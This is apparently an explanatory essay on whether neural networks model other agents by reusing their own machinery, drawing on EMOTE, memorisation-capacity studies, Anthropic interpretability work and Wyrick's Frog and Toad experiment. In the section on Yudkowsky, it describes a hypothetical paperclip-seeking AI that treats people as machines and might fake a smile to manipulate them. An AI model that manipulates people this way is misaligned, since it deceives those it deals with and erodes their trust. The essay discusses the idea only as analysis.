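Their system does this with two networks. One is a copy of the agent's own action-value function, which estimates how good each action is for the agent in a given situation. The other, the Imagination Network, redraws what the other agent sees before the copy evaluates it. In a 2023 version of the paper, Senadeera and colleagues illustrate this with one agent that collects green pellets and another that collects red ones. The Imagination Network learns to swap the colours, so that the first agent, given the redrawn scene, would move where the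 second agent moved. Training penalises any mismatch between the two moves and any change to the scene, so walls and floors mostly stay as they are. The system therefore needs no new database, as Gordon said, but Senadeera and colleagues did have to add and train a control mechanism, which Stich and Nichols had said would be necessary.

They used four games to compare EMOTE with a system that estimated the other agent's values with a separate network. In two of the games, the learning agent could open a door for the other agent, and in the other two it could earn points by harming the other agent. Both systems added the other agent's estimated rewards to the learning agent's own, so good estimates should have made the learning agent more considerate. The table gives the proportion of games in which it opened the door or did harm. EMOTE has two versions, one that redraws the scene feature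 by feature and one that redraws the whole image.

| | No model of the other | Separate model | EMOTE, by feature | EMOTE, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the door, first layout | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Opened the door, second layout | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Harmed the other, first game | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Harmed the other, second game | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

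EMOTE did better in two of the games and about equally well, or slightly worse, in the others, with margins of up to 0.15 on each figure. Senadeera and colleagues attribute the difference largely to scale. Values that an agent computes with its own function are in the same units as its own rewards, so the two can sensibly be added. The separate model's estimates had to be rescaled first, and in the second door layout they wrongly rated an open door as bad for the other agent.

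Reuse may not fully explain the result for that layout, though. When Senadeera and colleagues replaced the Imagination Network with a hand-written colour swap, the agent still estimated the other's values with its own function, but it opened the door in only 19% of games. The trained network sometimes redrew the button that opens the door as one of the agent's own pellets, because the other agent kept walking towards the door next to the button. Some of the extra help may therefore have come from this misreading. In another game, with three agents, EMOTE did about as well as the better of the methods that estimate each agent's rewards separately.

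Senadeera and colleagues expect the approach to do badly when the other agent's goals are more complex than the learner's or have no counterpart in the learner, as when one agent collects things and the other explores. The approach also doesn't show that concern for the other agent arises by itself, because the designers included that agent's rewards in the learner's training.

The grid-world observer that Kuhn and colleagues presented in August 2026 reuses the food collector's networks more loosely. It starts with copies of them, but training changes the copies, so it ends up as a separate model with its own weights. This may reduce the training data it needs, but it saves no storage unless the system can store only the changes.

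Kuhn and colleagues also wanted the observer to identify which things in its surroundings are agents. Almost any event could be an agent's doing, and they ask how a system could tell whether an apple wanted to fall off the table. They propose that something is probably an agent if a variation on the system's own workings predicts its behavior. The decoy, a random walker, fails this test, which is how the observer could ignore it. A general model of agents could presumably be used in the test just as well as the system's own workings. Kuhn and colleagues chose the original agent by hand because its structure was similar to that of the agent it had to predict, and they haven't tested how well the method works when the two are less alike.

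These systems differ in how much the model of the other agent depends on the self. If Raileanu's agent changes how it plays, its model of its partner changes at the same time. EMOTE updates its copy of the agent's values every few episodes. Nothing the food collector learned after the copying would affect Kuhn's observer. If ordinary training produced reuse like that in Kuhn's system, later changes in what a system valued for itself wouldn't automatically change its model of others.

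### Whether an AI would need to simulate

Engineers chose reuse in all of these systems. In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not need it. He accepts that people simulate one another, and attributes this to two limitations of the human brain. First, brains are too complex for anyone to work out within a lifetime how other minds function by observing the parts and building a theory, as we do with gravity or cars. But everyone has a brain very similar to the ones they want to predict, and can make it behave similarly. Second, brains can't rewire themselves quickly. Someone in a dark room, for example, can't temporarily use their visual cortex for hearing.

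An AI can do the equivalent easily, by swapping its vision program out to disk and giving the computing power to sound. Yudkowsky therefore sees no reason for it to put its own mind into a state like someone else's and risk mixing up the two. It could create a separate mind-instance, perhaps with different algorithms better suited to simulating a human. A system that maximises expected utility would treat another mind as a hypothesis like any other, only bigger. His example is a system that wants paperclips and must deal with people to get them. It would model them as machines with buttons to press and feel nothing when they smiled, though it might display a smile to manipulate them.

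Yudkowsky also explains how people came to have sympathy, which he thinks involves reinforcement as well as prediction. Wincing when a relative or ally winces leads to helpful behaviour in many situations, whereas an abstract desire for relatives to get what they want would have needed a definition of wanting. People already mirrored each other to predict each other, so sympathy required only a small change, and evolution tends to produce whichever improvement is closest. He thinks the same could happen in other evolved species.

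This part of the essay gives some support to empathy by default, because a network's training also works by small improvements to what is already there. But on Yudkowsky's account, sympathy evolved because it helped people's relatives survive and won them friends. Training would have to favor sympathy in some comparable way for a network to develop it.

The AI-safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued in the first comment under *Against empathy-by-default* that we predict other people by simulating them. Other people are the most important part of our environment and are hard to predict, but each of us has a brain that is extremely good at simulating a human, so using it is computationally efficient. According to Kulveit, the simulation also activates some of the machinery behind our own bodily sensations and goals, which leads to similar feelings.

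Byrnes accepts the claim about simulation but not the claim that concern for others comes with it. Another commenter gives the example of vividly modeling an opponent's dismay at a sudden comeback in a strategy game and chuckling with glee. The glee is a reaction to the simulated opponent rather than a copy of the opponent's feelings, and the commenter doubts that a more accurate simulation would change this.

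Kulveit and Yudkowsky mostly agree about people. Whether Kulveit's argument extends to an AI system depends on why that system is good at simulating humans. People can simulate other people because they are human themselves. An AI system may be able to do so only because it has learned from a great deal of human behaviour, in which case it already has a model of people and doesn't need to use itself as one.

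Yudkowsky's argument also has a gap, because he imagines an AI that decides how to use its computing power, and a network in training doesn't decide how to model anyone. If the network has good self-machinery, a few small changes to its weights might let it apply that machinery to the cook's situation and improve its forecasts straight away. A separate model would have to develop almost from nothing. This favours reuse early in training. A separate model could still develop later if the network has spare weights and the reused machinery keeps making the same mistakes about the cook.

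After training, a capable AI agent can make something like the choice Yudkowsky describes. It could start a copy of itself and tell the copy to play the cook, but the copy would have the same weights and predict the cook with the same machinery. To get a separate model, the agent would have to train a new network on data about the cook or write a program that predicts the cook some other way.

### Which agents the system learns about first

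So training will tend to build on whatever model of an agent the network already has, which depends on the data. A robot that learns by trial and error gets constant information about its own body, actions and rewards, but it may see the cook for only an hour a day. It will probably have working self-machinery long before it can predict anyone else, so reusing that machinery to predict others would be both possible and useful.

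Suppose that 9 megabits of any agent model are common to all agents, and that each agent's particulars take 1 megabit. A robot that has modelled only itself already has the 9 megabits, so it can reuse them and add the cook with 1 more megabit, whereas a separate model would take 10. As with training data, a predictor that has already pooled what 1,000 people have in common gains almost nothing by starting from itself, because adding another person takes 1 megabit either way.

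Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built a predictor of the second kind. Their network observes many simulated agents and learns to predict what each will do. Its weights store what the agents have in common, which the paper calls a "general theory of mind". The network then forms a short summary of how a particular agent differs from the others, based on observations of that agent. When it observed agents that could see only part of their surroundings, it implicitly learned that they can hold false beliefs, which is what the robot needs to know about the cook and the salt. It did this without self-machinery, since it is only an observer.

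Rabinowitz and colleagues contrast their work with that of Raileanu and colleagues, who assume that other agents are "functionally identical to oneself". The network built by Rabinowitz and colleagues makes weaker assumptions and so needs a large amount of training data, which *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists as a limitation. However, the network generalises well to kinds of agent it has never seen. A large language model has enough training data for this approach, but a robot that meets few people might not.

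A language model is an extreme case, because it learns about an enormous number of people before it has much of a self. In the first stage of training, it isn't pursuing anything in a world that responds to it, so it has few states of its own to learn from. By the time further training turns it into an assistant, it already has a detailed model of how agents behave. The smallest change that produces an assistant is probably to add one more character to that model and have the system output what it predicts that character would say.

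In such a system, self and other would share a lot of machinery, but the system would have first used it to model others and later applied it to itself. The system would also make its own decisions with a general agent model, which is the case that Stich and Nichols's criterion can't decide. It would start with knowledge of what people find good and bad. The assistant's apparent likes and dislikes might come from that knowledge. If so, value would have moved from others to the self, the opposite of what empathy by default describes.

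Reinforcement learning could change this, because it rewards the system for the results of its own actions. The system would learn to value things in its own situation, and the shared representations could then extend that value to other people's situations. But the system would have learned to tell many agents apart before it had anything of its own to value. A robot that spent years learning to act alone before it met anyone would be a better candidate for the kind of reuse that empathy by default needs.

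## Whether large networks have a reason to share

Training may not favour a shared model of agents in a network with room for two separate ones. Suppose again that a robot's separate models of itself and the cook take 20 megabits, and that a shared model with corrections takes 12. Saving 8 megabits matters a lot in a network that can store only 15, but much less in a large language model that can store billions of bits. Wyrick has a similar worry about networks big enough to memorise. If this spare-capacity objection is right, the case for reuse gets weaker as AI systems grow.

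Language models have much less spare capacity than their size suggests, and spare capacity alone doesn't cause training to build anything. The objection assumes that large networks have capacity to spare and that training would use it to build separate machinery for modeling other minds.

### How much a network can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of networks by training them on data with no patterns to learn. They made sequences of 64 tokens, the fragments of text that language models read, and drew each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. No token helps to predict any other, so a network can beat chance only by storing the sequences. Each token carries 11 bits, so the researchers could calculate how many bits a network had stored from how well it predicted the tokens.

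Their networks had between 100,000 and 20 million weights. As the datasets grew, the number of bits stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

Morris and colleagues mention a language model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store

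$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 \text{ bits} = 28.8 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 3.6 \text{ gigabytes}$$

They put its training text at about 7 terabytes, or half a byte per token. This looks too low for raw text, which would take up about 60 terabytes because a token of English averages about four characters. But 7 terabytes is a reasonable guess at the text's size after very good compression, and even that is about 1,900 times what the model could store. A model with a trillion weights could store about 450 gigabytes, which is still far too little.

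The calculation extrapolates from networks at least 400 times smaller, and the number of bits stored per weight varies with the network and how it is measured. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found only about 0.785 bits per weight in their own small transformers. At that rate, the 8-billion-weight model would hold about 0.8 gigabytes, which makes the shortage worse.

Morris and colleagues then trained networks on text from the web to see what happens when their capacity fills up. With small datasets, the networks stored individual passages. Their predictions of new text got worse as the amount of data approached their capacity, then improved rapidly once the data exceeded it. With enough data, the networks completed passages from their training text no more often than passages they had never seen, so their successes came from general patterns rather than recall.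 Morris and colleagues suggest that a network that can no longer store examples individually has to share information across them.

Language models are therefore not oversized for their data. However, a network can share information between millions of passages about people and still have a separate model of itself. A second agent model of 10 megabits would take up only about 0.035% of the 28.8 billion bits, but the network could use that space to store facts about medieval law or Finnish grammar instead. If the second agent model predicts nothing that the first doesn't, almost any other use of the space would reduce error more. Limited capacity therefore creates pressure against a redundant copy during training, though the pressure is probably weak when the copy is so small.

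### What training does with spare room

Song and Ye studied networks with spare capacity, using division in clock arithmetic. On a clock with seven hours, 3 times 4 makes 5, so 5 divided by 4 is 3. Their clocks had a prime number of hours, usually over a hundred. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the possible division problems and tested them on the rest. A network could memorise the training answers or learn a method that also solved the test problems.

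Many networks with well over the capacity needed to memorise the answers learned the general method without memorising first. Song and Ye explain this by speed. They timed how long each network took to memorise an equally large set of random answers and how long it took to learn division. Smaller networks learned division faster than they memorised. Larger networks memorised first and learned the method later, a delay known as grokking. Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times were equal was closely related to the size at which networks began to memorise first, although that change came at about a third fewer weights than predicted.

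Spare room matters in these experiments because it makes memorising quick. If $f$ is the fraction of a network's capacity that the answers would fill, the number of passes through the data needed to memorise them was about

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\, e^{11.11 f}$$

A network takes about 3,100 passes to memorise answers that would fill half its capacity, and about 37 to memorise answers that would fill a tenth. The spare-capacity objection is therefore partly right, because a big enough network can memorise before it generalises. But larger datasets take longer to memorise. Song and Ye predicted that above a prime of about 168, no network of any size would consistently memorise first. Some networks still did at 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199, where the training set contains only about 20,000 problems. Language models train on far more data and usually see most of it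 only a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise, though nobody has measured whether memorisation or generalisation comes first in a task like predicting people.

Reusing self-machinery to predict the cook would also have a head start over building a new model. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a study of 774 training runs on many languages, measured how long such a head start lasts when training language models. For networks of 2 billion weights, adapting a multilingual model to a single language gave better results than starting from scratch until training had used between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. After that, the network trained from scratch was better, and Longpre and colleagues don't know why. If predicting minds is similar, reuse would be ahead for a long time, but a system with enough data about the cook might eventually do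 better with a model built from scratch.

Large networks that memorise first often learn the general method later. Song and Ye cite an explanation by Varma and colleagues that depends on weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight stays large only if training to reduce error keeps pushing it back up. The general method can produce equally confident output with smaller weights than memorised answers need, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it.

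The same penalty should favour sharing, even in a network that is mostly empty. Let $R$ be the sum of the squared weights in the machinery that recognises an injury, and let $\tau$ be the sum for the agent tag, which keeps track of who is hurt. Weight decay then penalises the two arrangements in proportion to

$$\text{separate: } 2R \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } R + \tau$$

Sharing has the lower penalty whenever $\tau$ is less than $R$, regardless of how many weights are unused. But Varma and colleagues compared a general method with memorised answers. Two general models, one for the self and one for others, might both predict well. The pressure to merge them would then depend on how strong the weight decay is and whether small changes can merge them without first making the predictions worse.

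### Why unused neurons may stay unused

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analysed a simple network in which one layer supplies features to many tasks. A feature here is anything the layer detects that helps with a task. They proved that the best layer of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility,

$$u = \pi \lambda$$

where $\pi$ is how often the task occurs and $\lambda$ is how much of the task the feature accounts for. Their tasks have no features in common, but the same algebra covers tasks that do. The utilities then add up.

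Suppose a feature for injury accounts equally well for what happens after the system is damaged and after a person is hurt, so that $\lambda$ is 1 in both cases. People get hurt in 1% of the training examples and the system is damaged in 0.01%. A shared feature has a utility of 0.0101, a feature for people alone has 0.01, and a feature for the system alone has 0.0001. A narrow network with no room for features whose utility is below 0.001 could learn the shared feature, but not a separate one for the system. A wide network would have room for both.

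But a wide network learns a second feature only if something pushes its weights towards one. Huang and colleagues proved that common tasks change a network only through the part of their signal that it doesn't yet represent. If $\delta$ is the size of that part, the push on the weights is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$. When $\delta$ shrinks to 1% of its original size, the upper limit on the push falls to 10% of its original value. Once a shared injury feature accounts for both the system's own injuries and everyone else's, no error remains to train a second one.

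I think this is the best answer to the spare-capacity objection. Even with ten thousand unused neurons, training creates pressure to build a second model of injury only if the existing model makes mistakes that the second would correct. If those mistakes are about the difference between the robot and the cook, training pushes the network to represent that difference, and a small correction to the existing model may be enough.

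The answer works less well if the two features develop at the same time. A robot might learn about its own injuries from its sensors and about people's injuries from text, with little in the data to connect them. Each feature would predict its own data well, so no error would reveal the duplication. A large network could then end up with two models of injury because training never favored a single one.

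### Shared machinery in large language models

Large language models often reuse machinery even when a separate copy would take up almost no room. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One feature it uses responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. The same feature is active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model has to add 38 or 39 minutes to a time that ends in 6. It is also active when the model predicts the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which requires adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 for that volume instead of 1995.

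A network of that size surely had room to store the dates of one journal's volumes, but it used an addition feature that serves many other purposes. The researchers also gave the model the problem (4 + 5) * 3. The features for 4 + 5 normally push it to output 9, but here other features indicated that there was another step, and the model used the 9 to get 27. So a network can run the same machinery with or without its usual effect on the output. A system that reused its decision-making to predict the cook would need to do something similar to avoid reaching for the salt itself.

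Languages are a closer comparison, because they involve thousands of concepts and a label that marks which version applies. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, though only 10 were important enough to appear in the simplified diagrams of all three. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in the language of each prompt. In another test, they changed the features that track the language, and the model gave the same answer in a different language.

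To see how general this was, the researchers translated paragraphs on many topics and measured the proportion of active features the translations shared. Overlap was highest in the middle layers. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script. But the spare-capacity objection implies that the larger model should share less, since it had more room for separate features.

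A later check suggests that the overlap reflects meaning. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compared the first and last sentences of paragraphs in English and French. The last sentences shared more features than the first when the paragraphs were translations of each other, and fewer when they were unrelated. The overlap therefore depended more on meaning when the model had more context. *Circuits Updates* presents this result as preliminary.

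Results from other models show that size is only one influence on how much a network shares. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) looked for the features that best identify toxic text in each of several languages. The overlap between languages was somewhat stronger and more stable in a model with 8 billion weights than in one with 1.7 billion, but it was uneven and depended on how closely related the languages were. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared five models and found that the pattern of sharing depends on the model family. Two Qwen models had almost the same profile, with more sharing in deeper layers. Gemma already shared so much that a method for finding more shared structure made the results worse.

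Longpre and colleagues measured how many extra weights a network needs as it learns more languages. By their formula, a network handling four times as many languages equally well needs 1.4 times the weights and 32% less data per language. If the languages shared nothing, it would need about four times the weights and the same amount of data per language. The same formula gives about 1.18 times the weights for twice as many languages, well below the doubling that Millidge suggested for separate concepts of self and others.

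### Do minds work like languages?

These results make it likely that a large network would share concepts between itself and others where the concepts work in the same way. They are weaker evidence about whose concepts those would be. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer networks on five languages, with English making up from 20% to 90% of the text. They also trained one on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Every network shared features across languages in its middle layers, so sharing didn't require a dominant language as a template. If agents are like languages in this respect, a network could learn a general model of agents without starting from a model of itself.

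Harrasse and colleagues also found a few features in the last layers that encode which language is in use. By changing these features, they could suppress one language and substitute another. The features do roughly what an agent tag would do, and they show that a network can clearly mark which version of a concept it is using while sharing almost everything else. A four-layer network didn't have the pattern of shared middle layers and specialised outer ones. The pattern may require more layers, although the smaller network was also trained on different text.

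Matched examples may not be necessary either. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) varied the amount of translated text in the training data and found little or no effect on how similar the representations of different languages became. By analogy, a network might not have to see itself and a person in the same situation to represent both the same way.

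The analogy with languages is weakest where empathy by default most depends on it, in working out what an event means for the network's own plans. "Small" and "petit" mean nearly the same thing, and the difference matters mainly when the network chooses its next word. "I am losing power" and "the cook is losing blood" describe events that have some of the same consequences but call for different actions and have very different effects on the system's future reward. *The Same but Different* (2025), a case study of English and Chinese, found evidence that language models use the same circuit where the two languages use the same grammatical process. By that standard, a network should use the same machinery to notice an injury to itself or to someone else, but might well use separate machinery to work out what the injury means for its own plans.

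### When sharing gets in the way

Sharing causes interference when two tasks need different things from the same weight. Suppose that a single weight stands for how much an agent likes salt. The right value is 1 for the cook and 0 for the robot, and the cook appears in 99% of the examples. If training minimises the average squared error, it settles on

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99$$

The prediction is off by 0.01 for the cook and by 0.99 for the robot. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists three causes of such negative transfer: dissimilar tasks, unequal amounts of data, and gradients that push the weights in conflicting directions. The salt example has all three. Without a tag to separate the cases, shared machinery ends up describing the most common agent in the data, which for a language model is a human.

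Dissimilar languages interfere with each other too. Longpre and colleagues scored pairs of languages by how much learning one affects the amount of data needed to learn the other. A score of zero means no effect, and a negative score means harm. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39, though some close relatives, such as Spanish and Portuguese, helped each other. One language could help another without being helped in return. Adding languages harmed larger networks less.

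Huang and colleagues saw a similar benefit of size when they trained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights. They mixed ordinary text with rare examples of an invented task, learning an arbitrary order of 100 tokens. In a model with 20 million weights, training on ordinary text often moved the weights along the direction that mattered for the rare task, with an average similarity of 0.10, where 1 is full alignment. In a model with a billion weights, the similarity was close to zero. The small model tended to overwrite what it had learned about the rare task before the next examples arrived, while the large model retained enough for those examples to build on.

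A large network can therefore learn fine distinctions that a small one would lose, including rare facts about how the system differs from people. This supports part of the spare-capacity objection. If a language model's training data describes people ten thousand times as often as it describes the model, only a large model may have the capacity to learn the details about itself. But it could add those details to a general model of agents. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it would also learn a second copy of what it has already learned about people.

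Interference may behave differently in reinforcement learning, which is where a system would learn what is good for it. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that training on some mathematical problems lowered performance on others, and that the effect was worse in a model with 7 billion weights than in one with 1.5 billion. With many attempts per problem, the larger model could even solve fewer problems than the smaller one. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), adding other subjects to reinforcement learning on mathematics improved a model's results on 16 of 30 competition problems and worsened them on 11. Sharing helped overall, but the average alone would not show how often it hurt. Neither study involved modelling other agents, so they are little evidence on whether rewards for the system's own success would make its model of itself diverge from its model of people.

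Engineers can also reduce interference through a network's design. In a mixture of experts, a component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, known as experts. The router could send tokens about the system to some experts and tokens about people to others, which would make separate machinery easy to develop. But it chooses experts based on each token's representation. If earlier layers represent an injury in much the same way whether the system or a person has it, the router will tend to send both cases to the same experts, unless separating them improves the predictions.

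*I expected quite different argument for empathy*, a comment on Millidge's argument, accepts that learned reward models create the potential for empathy, but adds that a model with more information will learn to distinguish precisely between its own case and others'. I expect that too, and large networks are better at it than small ones. But the network could still use a single concept of injury, with a very reliable tag for whose injury it is.

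### What is easy for a genome and what is easy for training

People are the main example of minds that model others and also care about them, and some explanations of why they care depend on a kind of scarcity that AI systems don't have. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or around 750 megabytes. An adult brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, so the genome contains less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each one. It can't specify them individually, so it relies on general rules for growth and learning. A rule that makes people respond to signs of distress in anyone is probably much easier to encode than one that makes them respond only to relatives and useful allies, and on this account that is why people are kind to strangers.

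Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, discussed this explanation in a reply to Soares's essay on cosmopolitan values. He pointed out that people can easily tell relatives from strangers and the powerful from the weak, yet still care a little about all of them, so the explanation can't simply be that the genome had no room for the distinction. He also saw no convincing reason why the imperfections of a genome should lead to kindness and those of machine learning should not, and thought the reverse just as plausible. In his view, the argument depends on guesses about what is easy for gradient descent and what is easy for a genome that shapes a developing brain.

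Gradient descent adjusts every weight separately, using errors on particular examples. If sharing makes a network mistake the cook's hunger for its own, training can correct the weights responsible, often after relatively few mistakes. Evolution's feedback is much cruder because it depends on how many descendants an animal leaves, and evolution can't directly edit a concept that each brain learns after birth. Sharing that causes errors should therefore survive more easily in an evolved brain than in a trained network.

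Whatever the size of the genome, the brain itself seems to have far more room for its data than the language model with 8 billion weights. That model had about 1,900 tokens of text for every weight. A life of 80 years lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so an adult has some 40,000 synapses for every second of experience. The comparison is rough, because a second of experience contains much more than a token and a synapse isn't equivalent to a weight. If people predict one another by simulation, as Kulveit argues, they have plenty of room to do it another way, so a lack of storage can't be the whole reason they simulate. It may matter more that a human brain already works like the brains it has to predict.

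## What has been measured in trained networks

A large network may well develop one concept of injury for itself and everyone else, but only looking inside it can show whether it has. Researchers have looked inside game-playing agents, simulated robots and language models. They often find that a network represents another agent, and sometimes that it represents itself and the other agent with overlapping activity. It is much harder to tell whether the network predicts the other agent with the machinery it uses for itself.

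### Ways to measure overlap

Suppose a robot's network has 1,000 internal units, and we record them once while the robot's hand is on a hot stove and once while the cook's is. The simplest measure of overlap is the number of units that become active both times. If 100 units respond to each scene, we would expect about 10 to overlap by chance, so 60 would be a lot. But both scenes contain a stove, smoke and a hand, and similar inputs produce similar activity whether or not the network has a concept of injury. We can test for this with a third recording, perhaps of a tea towel on the stove. If 45 of the 60 shared units also respond to the towel, at most 15 of the 60 can be specific to injury.

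A probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of the units, that researchers train to read one fact from a network's activity. To measure overlap, they can train a probe to tell whether the robot is hurt and then test it, unchanged, on the cook. If it still works, that suggests the network encodes both injuries in a similar way. But the probe may only have learned to detect smoke, and the network may not use the information the probe picks up.

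Researchers can also find the few directions in which the network's activity changes most when the robot's condition changes, and do the same for the cook's condition. They can then calculate the angles between the two subspaces that these directions define. The cosine of an angle is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. This method can detect sharing that is spread thinly over many units, but similar inputs can make its results misleading too.

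Researchers have to interfere with the network to find out whether it uses what it shares. Ablation deletes part of the network's activity, and patching replaces part of it with activity from another situation. If ablating the robot's self-machinery makes its predictions of the cook worse, the network was probably using that machinery to predict the cook. Ablating the same amount elsewhere should harm those predictions less, and ablating the self-machinery should leave predictions about things that aren't agents, such as when the soup will boil, accurate.

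Even a clean result would rule out only a separate model of the cook. A general agent model would fail in the same way, because the robot would be using it for both itself and the cook. Detecting reuse requires a subtler change, like the left-hand preference in the earlier example.

### Frog and Toad

Wyrick built a game to encourage overlap between self and other, then looked for the network units responsible. Frog and Toad move along a strip 32 spaces wide and lose energy on rough ground. A character with no energy is stuck until it catches a fly or the other one helps. The strip scrolls only if both keep moving, so each has a reason to help the other. On each turn, a character can hop one space, leap five spaces for one unit of energy, jump for a fly, or spend one unit of energy to give the other character two.

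Random play produced about six million different game states. Wyrick wrote a function that labelled each state with roughly the best action for Frog, and trained networks to reproduce the labels from 100 numbers describing the state. The networks had 50 configurations, typically with one to three hidden layers of 5 to 50 units. Wyrick saved each network repeatedly during training, which gave more than 3,500 checkpoints to compare.

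The measure is the Checkpoint Mirror Neuron Index. For each unit $i$, let $\Delta^{\text{Frog}}_i$ be the rise in its average activity when only Frog is in distress, compared with states where neither character is, and let $\Delta^{\text{Toad}}_i$ be the same for Toad. With $N$ units, the index is

$$\text{index} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\left(\Delta^{\text{Frog}}_i,\ \Delta^{\text{Toad}}_i\right)$$

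Because the formula takes the smaller rise, a unit gets a high score only if it responds to both characters. In one network that Wyrick examined closely, a unit's average activity rose from 0.003 to 0.054 when Frog was in distress and to 0.039 when Toad was. The smaller rise adds about 0.037 to the sum. Another unit's activity rose from 0.020 to 0.074 for Toad but fell to 0.013 for Frog, so it lowers the sum slightly. Four of the 17 units in the first layer responded clearly to both characters.

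Wyrick explains high scores partly by "neural economy", which oversized networks are supposed to lack. Wyrick's examples of high and low scores don't support this explanation. The weight counts in the table follow from the layer sizes.

| | Five high-index checkpoints | Five low-index checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Units per layer | 9 to 15 | 10 or 11 |
| Weights | 1,017 to 1,560 | 1,140 to 1,386 |
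| Validation loss | 0.054 to 0.059 | 0.077 to 0.081 |
| Index | 0.0112 to 0.0123 | 0.0003 to 0.0005 |

The low-index networks had clearly higher validation loss, the error on game states that the networks hadn't trained on. They had learned the game less well, and may not yet have learned to detect distress at all. As a group, they are neither larger nor smaller than the others. For example, a network with two layers of 10 units scored about 25 times lower than either of two high-index networks, one with two layers of 9 units and the other with two layers of 11.

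None of the networks was big enough to memorise the data. Three layers of 50 units have about 10,200 weights. They could store about 37,000 bits at the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured in transformers. Storing the right action for each of six million states would take millions of bits. So the experiment didn't include the oversized networks that the theory describes.

The index also changes a lot within a single network during training, even though its capacity is fixed. In the training run that Wyrick plots, the index rises sharply when the loss first falls below about 0.06, then declines steadily while the network keeps improving. The closely examined network had reached a loss of 0.044, with an index of 0.0054, less than half the highest value. This may mean that the networks first learned to detect distress and then learned to tell whose it was.

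However, the index depends on the scale of the activity as well as its pattern. Wyrick's units pass on positive inputs in proportion and block negative ones. Doubling everything that feeds into a hidden layer and halving the weights out of it would therefore leave every decision the same but double that layer's contribution to the index.

The overlap may arise simply because the units add up the input codes. The input represents a hopping Frog as 4 and a hopping Toad as 5, but represents either of them as 9 when in distress. Wyrick deliberately used the same code for both so that the network couldn't tell them apart when both were in distress. The sum of the codes is 9 when both are hopping, 13 when only Toad is in distress, 14 when only Frog is, and 18 when both are. The activity of all four responsive units follows the same order. In one of them, it rises from its level when both are hopping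 by 0.035, 0.044 and 0.096, roughly in proportion to the sum's rises of 4, 5 and 9. These units may do more than add, but a network that only added the codes could still have a high index.

Wyrick also traced where the four units lead. Their strongest route runs through a second-layer unit that favours leaping, which Wyrick interprets as self-preservation. Two other units favour helping. One gets its input from units that respond mainly to Toad's distress. The other combines those inputs with three of the four units, and Wyrick sees it as a basis for affective empathy. In this network, shared distress led most strongly to Frog looking after itself, and both routes to helping used information about whose distress it was.

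Wyrick inferred these routes from the connection weights and didn't ablate any units, so it is unclear how much each route matters. The labels specified when Frog should help, so any network that learned them would help Toad with or without overlap, and the networks' helpfulness isn't evidence of empathy by default.

### Agents that model their partners

A network can learn to represent another agent without labels of this kind. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents to make soup with a partner in a simulated kitchen. Each agent had a recurrent network, which has a memory because it carries activity over from one moment to the next. Some partners were quick at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, and others were the reverse. The agent could tell its partner which job to do, and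 it was trained only to produce more soup.

The researchers then paired trained agents with 46 different partners and used probes to read the partners' speeds from the agents' memories. At the start of an episode the probes did no better than chance, but they improved as the agent gained experience with its partner. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through with one that had the opposite strengths. The agents reassigned the jobs, and production recovered.

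The agents learned more about their partners when they could use the knowledge. The probes worked best on agents that had trained with many partners and could assign the jobs. Agents that had trained with many partners but couldn't assign jobs encoded less about their partners' speeds than agents that had only ever worked with one. A language model is different, because any predictable detail about a person can lower its error, whether or not the detail is useful for anything else.

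Another version of the agent couldn't see its partner. It perceived only its own square, its orientation and whatever it was holding, yet it averaged 9.43 soups per episode with unfamiliar partners. An agent that had trained with a single partner averaged 5.8, and one without a memory averaged 1.08. The agent that couldn't see its partner had to infer the partner's competence entirely from its own experience, so its model of the partner may be little more than a record of how well the work is going.

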